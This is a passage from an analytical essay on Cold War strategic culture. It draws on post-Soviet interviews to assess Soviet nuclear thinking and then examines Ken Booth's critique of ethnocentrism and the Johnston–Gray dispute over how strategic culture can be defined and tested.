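After the Cold War, Soviet documents from after 1963 were still almost entirely closed, but American researchers could put these questions to people who had helped make Soviet policy. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, collected interviews with more than twenty former Soviet officers, weapons specialists and officials. Hines also drew on the interviews for his thesis. Those interviewed included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff; Vitalii Kataev, who had spent eighteen years in the Communist Party department that oversaw the arms industry; and Danilevich, who had led the team that wrote a secret three-volume directive on strategy.

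Hines asked everyone the same questions where he could and tried to interview them alone. Many distrusted him at first, and he had to meet some of them repeatedly over three or four years before they would say anything useful. The interviewees were also recalling events from up to thirty years earlier, and had reason to portray themselves as cautious.

Sometimes they contradicted one another. Several described a system called Dead Hand. Once the leadership had enabled it, it would have launched Soviet missiles automatically if its sensors detected nuclear explosions. General Varfolomei Korobushin said it existed and was still working. Viktor Surikov said he had helped design it but that Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

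Hines also had a stake in the debate he was judging. As an analyst in the 1980s, he had argued that the General Staff wanted to keep a European war conventional, while some colleagues saw the Soviet Union as eager to use nuclear weapons. The testimony does have some independent support, including lectures that an Afghan colonel copied at the Soviet General Staff academy between 1973 and 1975.

### Would Moscow have held back?

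The witnesses' answers mostly support Snyder, though Soviet planners had thought about limited strikes more than Soviet statements suggested. Until 1976 the General Staff mainly expected a massive nuclear exchange followed by fighting on land. It then added a phase of limited strikes, which it expected to last several days at most. From 1978 officers discussed how to answer an American strike in Europe. If the Americans fired 20 weapons, the Soviets might fire back 15 or 30, but the officers thought it best to fire an equal number at similar targets. One of their strike packages would have sent six missiles to Europe and two to the United States, so that American territory would not be exempt.

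This is quite close to what American theory expected. But Danilevich admitted that the officers closest to the planning had no idea whether they could carry it out, and Korobushin said the rocket forces neither planned nor practised such strikes. According to Kataev, the party and military leaders at the meetings he attended never accepted selective nuclear use, even on the battlefield.

Kataev repeated the official line that a single warhead would bring a full response. Hines then gave him a case like Snyder's, asking whether the Politburo's inner circle would really have launched everything if three American missiles had hit isolated military targets in Siberia and the Soviet Far East. Kataev stood up, struggled for some time, and said, "I just don't know."

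An American president could hardly have been more confident of Soviet restraint than Kataev was, so Snyder's advice not to count on it was sound, even though Soviet leaders might well have shown some. Warner (1989), in *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, reached a similar view. He found that Soviet writers on doctrine were interested in limiting nuclear use but rejected the idea that anyone could fight a nuclear war in a highly limited way.

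Schlesinger, who had promoted limited options as defence secretary, told Hines that they could work even if Soviet leaders did not believe in them. If Moscow expected a few American strikes to lead to total war, it would be more careful not to provoke them. That is a reasonable defence of limited options as a threat, but it doesn't help a president decide whether to carry out the threat.

Snyder had expected beliefs to change slowly, but the General Staff began studying limited strikes in the early 1970s, in response to American discussion of them, and by the end of the decade had revised how it expected a war to unfold. Many Western observers missed this change. McConnell's *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development* (1985) described a still widespread belief that Soviet doctrine had hardly changed since the early 1960s.

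### Superiority without victory

Team B was right that the Soviet Union sought superiority. Danilevich said that it did, and that the United States did too. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, said that the Soviet leadership officially adopted parity only after 1985. Both men denied that the leadership had ever regarded mutual vulnerability as desirable. This counts against Garthoff's view that Soviet leaders accepted mutual vulnerability, which according to Hines was based on published sources and conversations with Soviet diplomats. Garthoff's view of deterrence had better support. Akhromeev said the Soviet Union had accepted deterrence by the late 1960s, and other witnesses described a policy of "not allowing" American leaders to think they could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

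The witnesses' reason for seeking superiority was different from the one Team B gave. They believed that new technology could upset any balance, so the only stable arrangement was for one side to be clearly ahead, and for their own safety it had to be theirs. They did not think superiority would let them win a nuclear war. In 1968 the head of the leading missile research institute presented Grechko and other officials with calculations showing that the Soviet Union could not win such a war even if it struck first. Four years later Danilevich watched Leonid Brezhnev take part in an exercise that simulated an American first strike, with 80 million Soviet dead and 85 percent of industry destroyed. When officers asked Brezhnev to press a button to retaliate, he turned pale and asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

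Pipes had argued that Soviet leaders believed the better-prepared country could win a nuclear war and emerge as a viable society. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, found that the interviews do not support him. The handling of the 1972 findings damages his method even more. The General Staff never circulated them, and in later models analysts assumed that some American warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the predicted losses more acceptable. Tsygichko said that ideology required an official belief in victory. Team B had insisted that Communist rulers cannot tell their own people things they don't mean, but here the rulers were misleading their own officers. One point in Pipes's favour is that, according to Danilevich, planners thought survival possible until the early 1980s.

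Team B came closest to being right when it suggested that Soviet leaders might settle for enough of an advantage to use their conventional armies without fear of American escalation. By the late 1970s the General Staff was working on a plan to reach the Rhine with conventional weapons alone, in about a week on optimistic assumptions. It hoped that the SS-20, a mobile missile able to hit targets all over Europe, would deter NATO from using nuclear weapons during the advance. One general implied that the missile had made some officers more eager for war, but Hines concluded that neither side wanted one.

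Team B had also inferred Soviet aims from the number of Soviet weapons, but several witnesses said that this number owed more to the arms industry than to strategy. At one point the Soviet Union was developing twelve ICBMs at once. In 1969 its senior defence officials could not choose between two new missiles, so they ordered both. When Dmitrii Ustinov, who had long overseen the arms industry, became defence minister in 1976, General Makhmut Gareev said the military felt they had "been taken over by the enemy". Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the interviews, was not convinced that industry had mattered so much. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, argues that the build-up had not left the United States open to a disarming attack, and Hines's description of Soviet missiles as inaccurate and hard to control supports this view.

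### Culture or circumstances?

Several Soviet choices that look cultural also have simpler explanations. A limited nuclear war would probably have taken place in Europe, next to the Soviet Union and an ocean away from the United States, so Soviet leaders had good reason to insist that no such war was possible. They also lacked suitable weapons for one. Some of their missiles for use in Europe carried warheads about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and they had no nuclear artillery there until 1982. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet officials understood why Americans considered heavy land-based missiles destabilising. The Soviet Union kept building these missiles because they were cheap and because geography made it hard to deploy submarines.

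The political scientist Brendan Green goes further and argues, according to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, that nuclear stalemate is fragile and that governments therefore have rational reasons to compete for an advantage. On that view, the Soviet witnesses who called the balance unstable were making an ordinary strategic judgement, and Americans made much the same one when they built more accurate missiles.

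Soviet leaders also disagreed. Grechko wanted to be able to strike first, but Kosygin, the premier, forbade officials even to discuss pre-emption. They shared a national history, so that history alone cannot explain their disagreement.

Culture is more useful for explaining why some differences between the two countries lasted so long. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), American and Soviet officials still disagreed in the arms talks of the 1980s about how a treaty should promote stability. They never resolved this disagreement, and the 1991 START treaty reflected the American view.

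It also helps to explain Soviet fears. Almost all the witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. They cited the accuracy of American missiles, new missile deployments in Europe, and the directive on nuclear war that Carter approved in 1980, which they read as a plan to kill the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack. Their testimony contradicts Team B's picture of a confident power waiting for the right time to act. Some accounts exaggerate Soviet fear, however. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes the common story that a NATO exercise in November 1983 nearly caused a nuclear war.

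Part of the Soviet fear came from mirror imaging. In the mid-1960s Tsygichko took part in tests that set off explosions in the ground near missile silos. The blasts jammed silo doors from far away, and under some conditions an explosion a kilometre off could push a whole silo three metres out of the earth. Soviet officers assumed that American scientists had run the same tests and got the same results. When satellite photographs showed American silos standing close together under thin covers, the General Staff concluded that nobody could expect the missiles to survive an attack, so the United States must intend to fire them first. Soviet officials routinely called them first-strike weapons for the next twenty years. But American analysts counted a silo as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible from a satellite, so they had never thought their own silos were so easy to disable.

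## What did Ken Booth mean by ethnocentrism, and does studying culture cure it?

The Soviet officers who judged American silos by Soviet tests took their own way of measuring damage for granted. That was enough to make them misread Americans, even without despising them. In *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*, Booth (1979) regarded this as a habit of every society and argued that strategists had hardly noticed how often it misled them.

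Booth used the word "ethnocentrism" in three related senses. The American sociologist W. G. Sumner introduced it in 1906 for the feeling that one's own group is the centre of everything, usually along with a belief that it is better than the rest. Social scientists also use it for the faulty method of studying another society with the concepts and standards of one's own. It can also mean being culture-bound, or unable to put one's own attitudes aside and imagine the world as a foreigner sees it.

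Suppose three American analysts, Adams, Baker and Clark, are studying the Soviet shelter programme. Adams believes American strategic thinking is the most advanced in the world, and expects Soviet officials to stop building shelters once they catch up. Baker has no such pride. He asks whether the shelters would save enough people to make a first strike worth the risk, finds that they wouldn't, and concludes that Soviet leaders can't take the programme seriously. He mistakenly assumes they judge shelters by that test, when they may just want fewer people to die. Clark avoids both errors and has read the Soviet manuals, but she still can't imagine how a shelter looks to an official who lived through the German invasion.

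Adams needs humility and Baker needs better questions. It is harder to say what Clark needs. Booth thought nobody can completely shed their own cultural conditioning, so he could offer her only a partial remedy.

### The standard opponent

Booth complained that strategists were "remarkably incurious about the character of their enemies and allies". They could get by without such knowledge because they theorised about a standard opponent, whom he called "rational Strategic Man". Whatever his country, this figure weighs gains, losses and probabilities and picks the option that best serves his values. The reasoning may be sound, but a strategist who knows nothing about a real opponent tends to assume that the opponent shares his own values.

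In *Out of the Wilderness*, the strategist Colin Gray (2006) gives the example of Japan and the United States in 1940–41. American officials tried to coerce Japan without seeing that they were threatening its honour as well as its interests. Japanese leaders failed to see that an attack on Pearl Harbor would bring a total war they could not win. Honour may not be the whole explanation, since the American embargo was also cutting off Japan's oil, which gave its leaders a reason to fight sooner.

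Planners usually assess a threat by asking what a rival can do and intends to do. Booth added that each side acts on its own image of the other's capabilities and intentions, and that image may be as wrong as the Soviet General Staff's image of American silos. No amount of cultural knowledge can make a government certain that another's weapons are for defence, but errors like this make the problem worse. Leaders who also assume that everyone can see their peaceful intentions will mistake the other side's precautions for aggression.

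Booth accepted that ethnocentrism is sometimes useful from a narrow military viewpoint. For example, Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, mentions that from 1942 to 1945 Hitler tried to draw strength from a common German belief that Germany had a historic duty to protect Europe from barbarians to the east. That belief may have helped to keep German soldiers fighting, but Hitler's contempt for the Russians had also made it easier for him to invade them.

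### How strategists learn it

Booth thought the profession encouraged the error. *The Mote in Their Eye*, published by The Strategy Bridge, quotes him comparing strategy without enemies to "a house without walls". Planners have to plan against someone, so they have a professional reason to find an enemy whether or not one exists.

Booth (1994), in *Security and Self*, later described how the profession had changed him. When he began teaching strategy in 1967, he was stunned that colleagues whose careers depended on the Soviet threat knew little or nothing about the Soviet Union, and didn't seem to think it mattered. As a student he had criticised the American war in Vietnam, but by 1968–69 he was explaining it in the language of power politics. He had learned nothing new about the war, but he had become a "defence intellectual" and talked like one. Students who absorbed the profession's assumptions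 passed their exams, found jobs and taught the same assumptions to the next class.

Official patrons added to the pressure. Parts of the US Navy took an interest in Booth's work until he argued that nobody would invent the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean if it did not already exist, after which they never asked him to speak again.

This is one man's recollection, written after he had broken with the field. "Incurious" is too sweeping, since Ermarth, Garthoff, Lambeth and Snyder had all produced close studies of Soviet thinking before Booth's book came out. His complaint fits the general theorists of deterrence and limited war much better than it fits specialists on the Soviet Union, from whom he had learned a great deal. A series of seminars on the Soviet navy, held at Dalhousie University in Canada in the early 1970s, covered subjects from shipbuilding programmes to the differences between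 Russian and English words for "deterrence" and "defence". The meetings generally confirmed his view that the West should be relaxed about the Soviet Union, which "seemed more threatened than threatening". Former Soviet officials later supported his view that the country felt threatened, as almost all of them had feared an American first strike. His view that it was less threatening looks weaker, given the General Staff's plan for an advance to the Rhine.

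### Seeing the enemy from inside

Booth's remedy was cultural relativism. He used the term for a method in which an observer tries to put his own standards aside while he studies a society, and to describe it as its own members would. He did not mean the view that all values are equally good, which is how people often use the term.

A relativist would begin by finding out what the Soviet leaders in particular most feared losing, whereas McNamara's planners began with a general theory of deterrence and worked out how much of the Soviet population and industry they had to threaten. Booth thought that starting with doctrine put "the theoretical cart before the actual horse". He also wanted strategists to retrain and draw on other disciplines, to the point of abolishing the kind of "academic strategists" that had emerged over the previous twenty years.

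Richard Pipes is an awkward case for this remedy. He had studied Russia as a historian long before he took up Soviet nuclear doctrine, yet the later testimony contradicts his view of what Soviet leaders believed about winning a nuclear war. Knowing a society well helps an analyst but doesn't prevent him from reasoning badly about it.

Booth also passed over a difficulty with the method. He quoted a description of the relativist as aiming to see others "as they see themselves or as they wish to be seen". The two can be very different, as when Soviet ideology required officers to profess a belief in victory. Even a sincere self-image may be a poor guide to conduct. Stone, Twomey and Lavoy (2005), in *Comparative Strategic Cultures Workshop*, report that Andrew Scobell, a specialist on the Chinese army, thinks Chinese leaders fervently believe their country has a uniquely peace-loving and defensive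 tradition. Scobell also found them ready to use force assertively, while insisting each time that it was defensive and a last resort. An analyst who described China exactly as its leaders saw it would therefore underestimate how readily they might fight.

Booth's criticism also applies to people who exaggerate how foreign an enemy is. His first sense of ethnocentrism included a general suspicion of foreigners' motives and ways of thinking, so an analyst who decides that the enemy is a fanatic beyond understanding still treats his own group as the standard. In *Caveat Emptor*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2023) calls this "maximum difference imaging", the opposite of mirror imaging. One of his examples is the American belief that the Chinese excel at long-term strategy and deception because of a tradition of non-linear thinking. Chinese stereotypes of Americans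 as bent on domination, and of themselves as inherently peaceful, also exaggerate the difference between the two.

In *Nuclear Strategy and National Style*, a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, Gray (1981) avoided assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans but drifted towards exaggerating the differences. He argued that the United States had designed its forces and its arms control policy around "a substantially fictional Soviet Union" that shared American ideas about stability, and later evidence supports him on that point. But he also said that Soviet leaders would treat nuclear war purely as war, with no element of bargaining, and that they feared for the essential assets of the state rather than for its citizens. The General Staff's study of equal replies to a limited strike came close to bargaining, however, and Brezhnev's distress at the 1972 exercise could have been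 as much about the dead as about the ruined industry.

Gray used this picture to recommend that the United States build forces able to limit damage at home, "for deterrence and coercion". The policy may have been sensible, but readers who doubted his account of Soviet culture had much less reason to accept it.

### Can culture explain what it includes?

By 1990 Snyder was uneasy about how others had used his idea. He subtitled his chapter in a book on American and Soviet strategy, to which Booth also contributed a chapter, "Caveat Emptor", or "let the buyer beware" (Snyder 1990, *The Concept of Strategic Culture*). According to Echevarria (2013), in *Strategic Culture*, Snyder complained that he had offered the concept as an alternative to models of a generic rational actor, but others were using it to predict what states would do and to justify particular defence policies. Echevarria thinks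 Snyder was partly to blame, because people are likely to make predictions from a theory in which old attitudes survive changed conditions.

Booth defended the idea of strategic culture in *The Concept of Strategic Culture Affirmed*. He defined it as a nation's traditions, values, attitudes, patterns of behaviour, habits, symbols, achievements and ways of solving problems, so far as they concern the threat or use of force.

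Including "patterns of behaviour" in the definition of strategic culture makes it easy to argue in a circle. An analyst might say that the Soviet Union built shelters because its strategic culture favoured preparing to fight, then cite the shelters as evidence of that culture. This renames the behaviour without explaining it. No evidence could prove him wrong, either, because if the Soviet Union had left its cities exposed, he could have said that its culture favoured restraint. Booth's book already had this problem, because it defined culture as a set of patterns "of and for behaviour". A pattern for behaviour, such as a rule that cadets learn, might explain what officers later do, but a pattern of behaviour is the conduct that needs explaining.

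From 1995, Johnston made this objection central to his attack on the early writers, including Snyder and Gray. He argued that by combining thought and action in one concept, they implied that a given culture always led to one kind of conduct. Because they also included geography, technology and ideology, each of which might be a rival explanation, he said no evidence could count against the concept.

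Johnston's own definition excludes behaviour. He looks for a group's answers to three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. People who think conflict is constant, disputes are winner-take-all and force is effective will rank force high among their options. A researcher can then compare that ranking with what the government does, and check whether some other factor predicts the government's behaviour better. Johnston lists several factors that might, including the adversary's actions, domestic opposition, leaders' personalities and organisations' standard procedures.

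Gray replied in 1999 that nobody can separate culture from conduct, because the people who act are already products of a culture. He compared Johnston to a doctor who treats minds and bodies as entirely separate. For Gray, culture was the context of action, both surrounding it and weaving it together. It could help someone understand what an action meant, but it was not a reliable cause. He admitted that his own early writing might have been "perilously tautological", and recommended that readers try to combine the two approaches.

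Gray's main example was Britain, traditionally a naval power, which sent a huge army to fight in France in the First World War. He conceded that strategic culture did not explain that choice. He thought it explained why the role felt so foreign to the British, and why so many decided afterwards that Britain should never fight that way again.

This at least implies a claim historians can check, that Britain should have gone back to its naval tradition. Many Britons wanted to in the 1920s and 1930s. But Gray himself pointed out in 2006 that Britain planned to send at least 40 divisions to the continent in 1939–40, and that its forces prepared to fight on the North German plain from the late 1940s through the 1980s. He called the twentieth century Britain's "continental century" and took it as a sign that strategic cultures can adapt. This military planning is also good evidence that the location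 of Britain's enemies mattered more than its naval tradition.

Gray was right that no official makes decisions from outside a culture, but since this is true of every decision, it cannot explain why one differs from another. Echevarria similarly objects to treating culture as context, arguing that anything that explains behaviour must also partly determine it. Offering interpretations instead of predictions doesn't avoid the difficulty. If one analyst interprets shelters as preparation to win a war and another interprets them as a sign of fear, they should expect different conduct in a crisis, and at most one of them will be right.

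Johnston's definition also has a weakness, because some of what armies pass on is habit rather than stated belief. Drills and war stories may teach officers to dislike waiting for an attack, even if they never form an opinion about how well violence works. By 2006 Gray doubted that his quarrel with Johnston really mattered. It probably doesn't matter much to someone who only wants a reminder that enemies may think differently, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether culture caused a particular decision.

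### Telling culture from other causes

Soviet officers' attachment to pre-emption is a good test case. It outlasted the slow-fuelling missiles that had first justified it, which favours a cultural explanation. But officers also had a technical reason, because Soviet estimates of how many missiles would survive an attack were low. Evidence that officers disliked retaliation even though they believed it would work would point more clearly to culture.

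If geography was the cause, officers in other land powers with enemies nearby should have felt the same way, whatever their history. If organisational interest was the cause, opinion should have followed people's jobs, with commanders of missile forces in favour and civilian leaders wary. The disagreement between Grechko, the defence minister, and Kosygin, the premier, fits that pattern. If culture was the cause, officers with the same jobs and weapons should have differed according to what they had lived through or learned as cadets. Those who remembered 1941 should have been more attached to striking first than younger colleagues. To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher would have to establish what the officers had learned from textbooks, training and memoirs before looking at what they recommended.

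The concept's early proponents also disagreed about when culture should matter most. Gray expected culture to show most clearly in hurried decisions, when people fall back on what they already know. Snyder had warned that in a crisis the pressures of the moment might outweigh doctrine. Brezhnev's reluctance to press the button, even in an exercise, supports Snyder's view, but it is only one case.

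Narrower claims are easier to test. Participants at the workshop that Stone and colleagues describe could not agree on a definition of strategic culture, or on whether they needed one. But Twomey considered only military doctrine. He argued that China's doctrine of People's War distorted Beijing's view of American intentions and capabilities in the Korean War and led to unnecessary escalation. Historians can check this because the doctrine and the decisions left separate records. Lavoy applied a theory of "strategic myths" to turning points in Pakistan's foreign policy. These myths are beliefs that particular leaders hold and build into laws and procedures. He concluded that the theory explained the turning points better than national culture or power politics did.

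Studying beliefs at this level also reduces the risk of stereotyping. Gray thought some stereotyping was unavoidable and occasionally accurate. He noted that many American soldiers entered the Second World War expecting a rigid German army, while British soldiers correctly expected a flexible one. But the British had learned this by fighting the Germans in 1914–18 and 1940–41, while the Americans had relied on an idea of the German character.

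Johnston advises analysts to expect several strategic cultures within one country, to allow that the dominant one may change or may resemble their own, and to avoid giving any of them a national name. An analyst would therefore describe the beliefs of the people now making decisions in Beijing, rather than "Chinese strategic culture." In China he identifies a highly militaristic culture, a more ordinary one concerned with national interests, and a liberal one based on faith in trade and international institutions.

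In his 1994 reflections, Booth called himself a "fallen realist" and argued that theories about security produce the facts that strategists think they observe. This goes further than his book and is hard to reconcile with it. Cultural relativism is worth the effort only if some descriptions of an enemy are more accurate than others, and Booth presented his claim that the Soviet Union was more threatened than threatening as an accurate one.

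Governments also face practical limits on how well they can understand other societies. Gray listed eleven pitfalls in cultural analysis in a 2006 study, which the National Institute for Public Policy, which he had co-founded, republished in 2026. He warned in the study that training real experts on a foreign society takes years or even decades, and thought a government could at most hope for good enough knowledge of some likely friends and the most probable enemies. That knowledge also has to come in time to be useful. Gray observed that by June 1944, even a perfect understanding of the United States would not have helped Japanese leaders.
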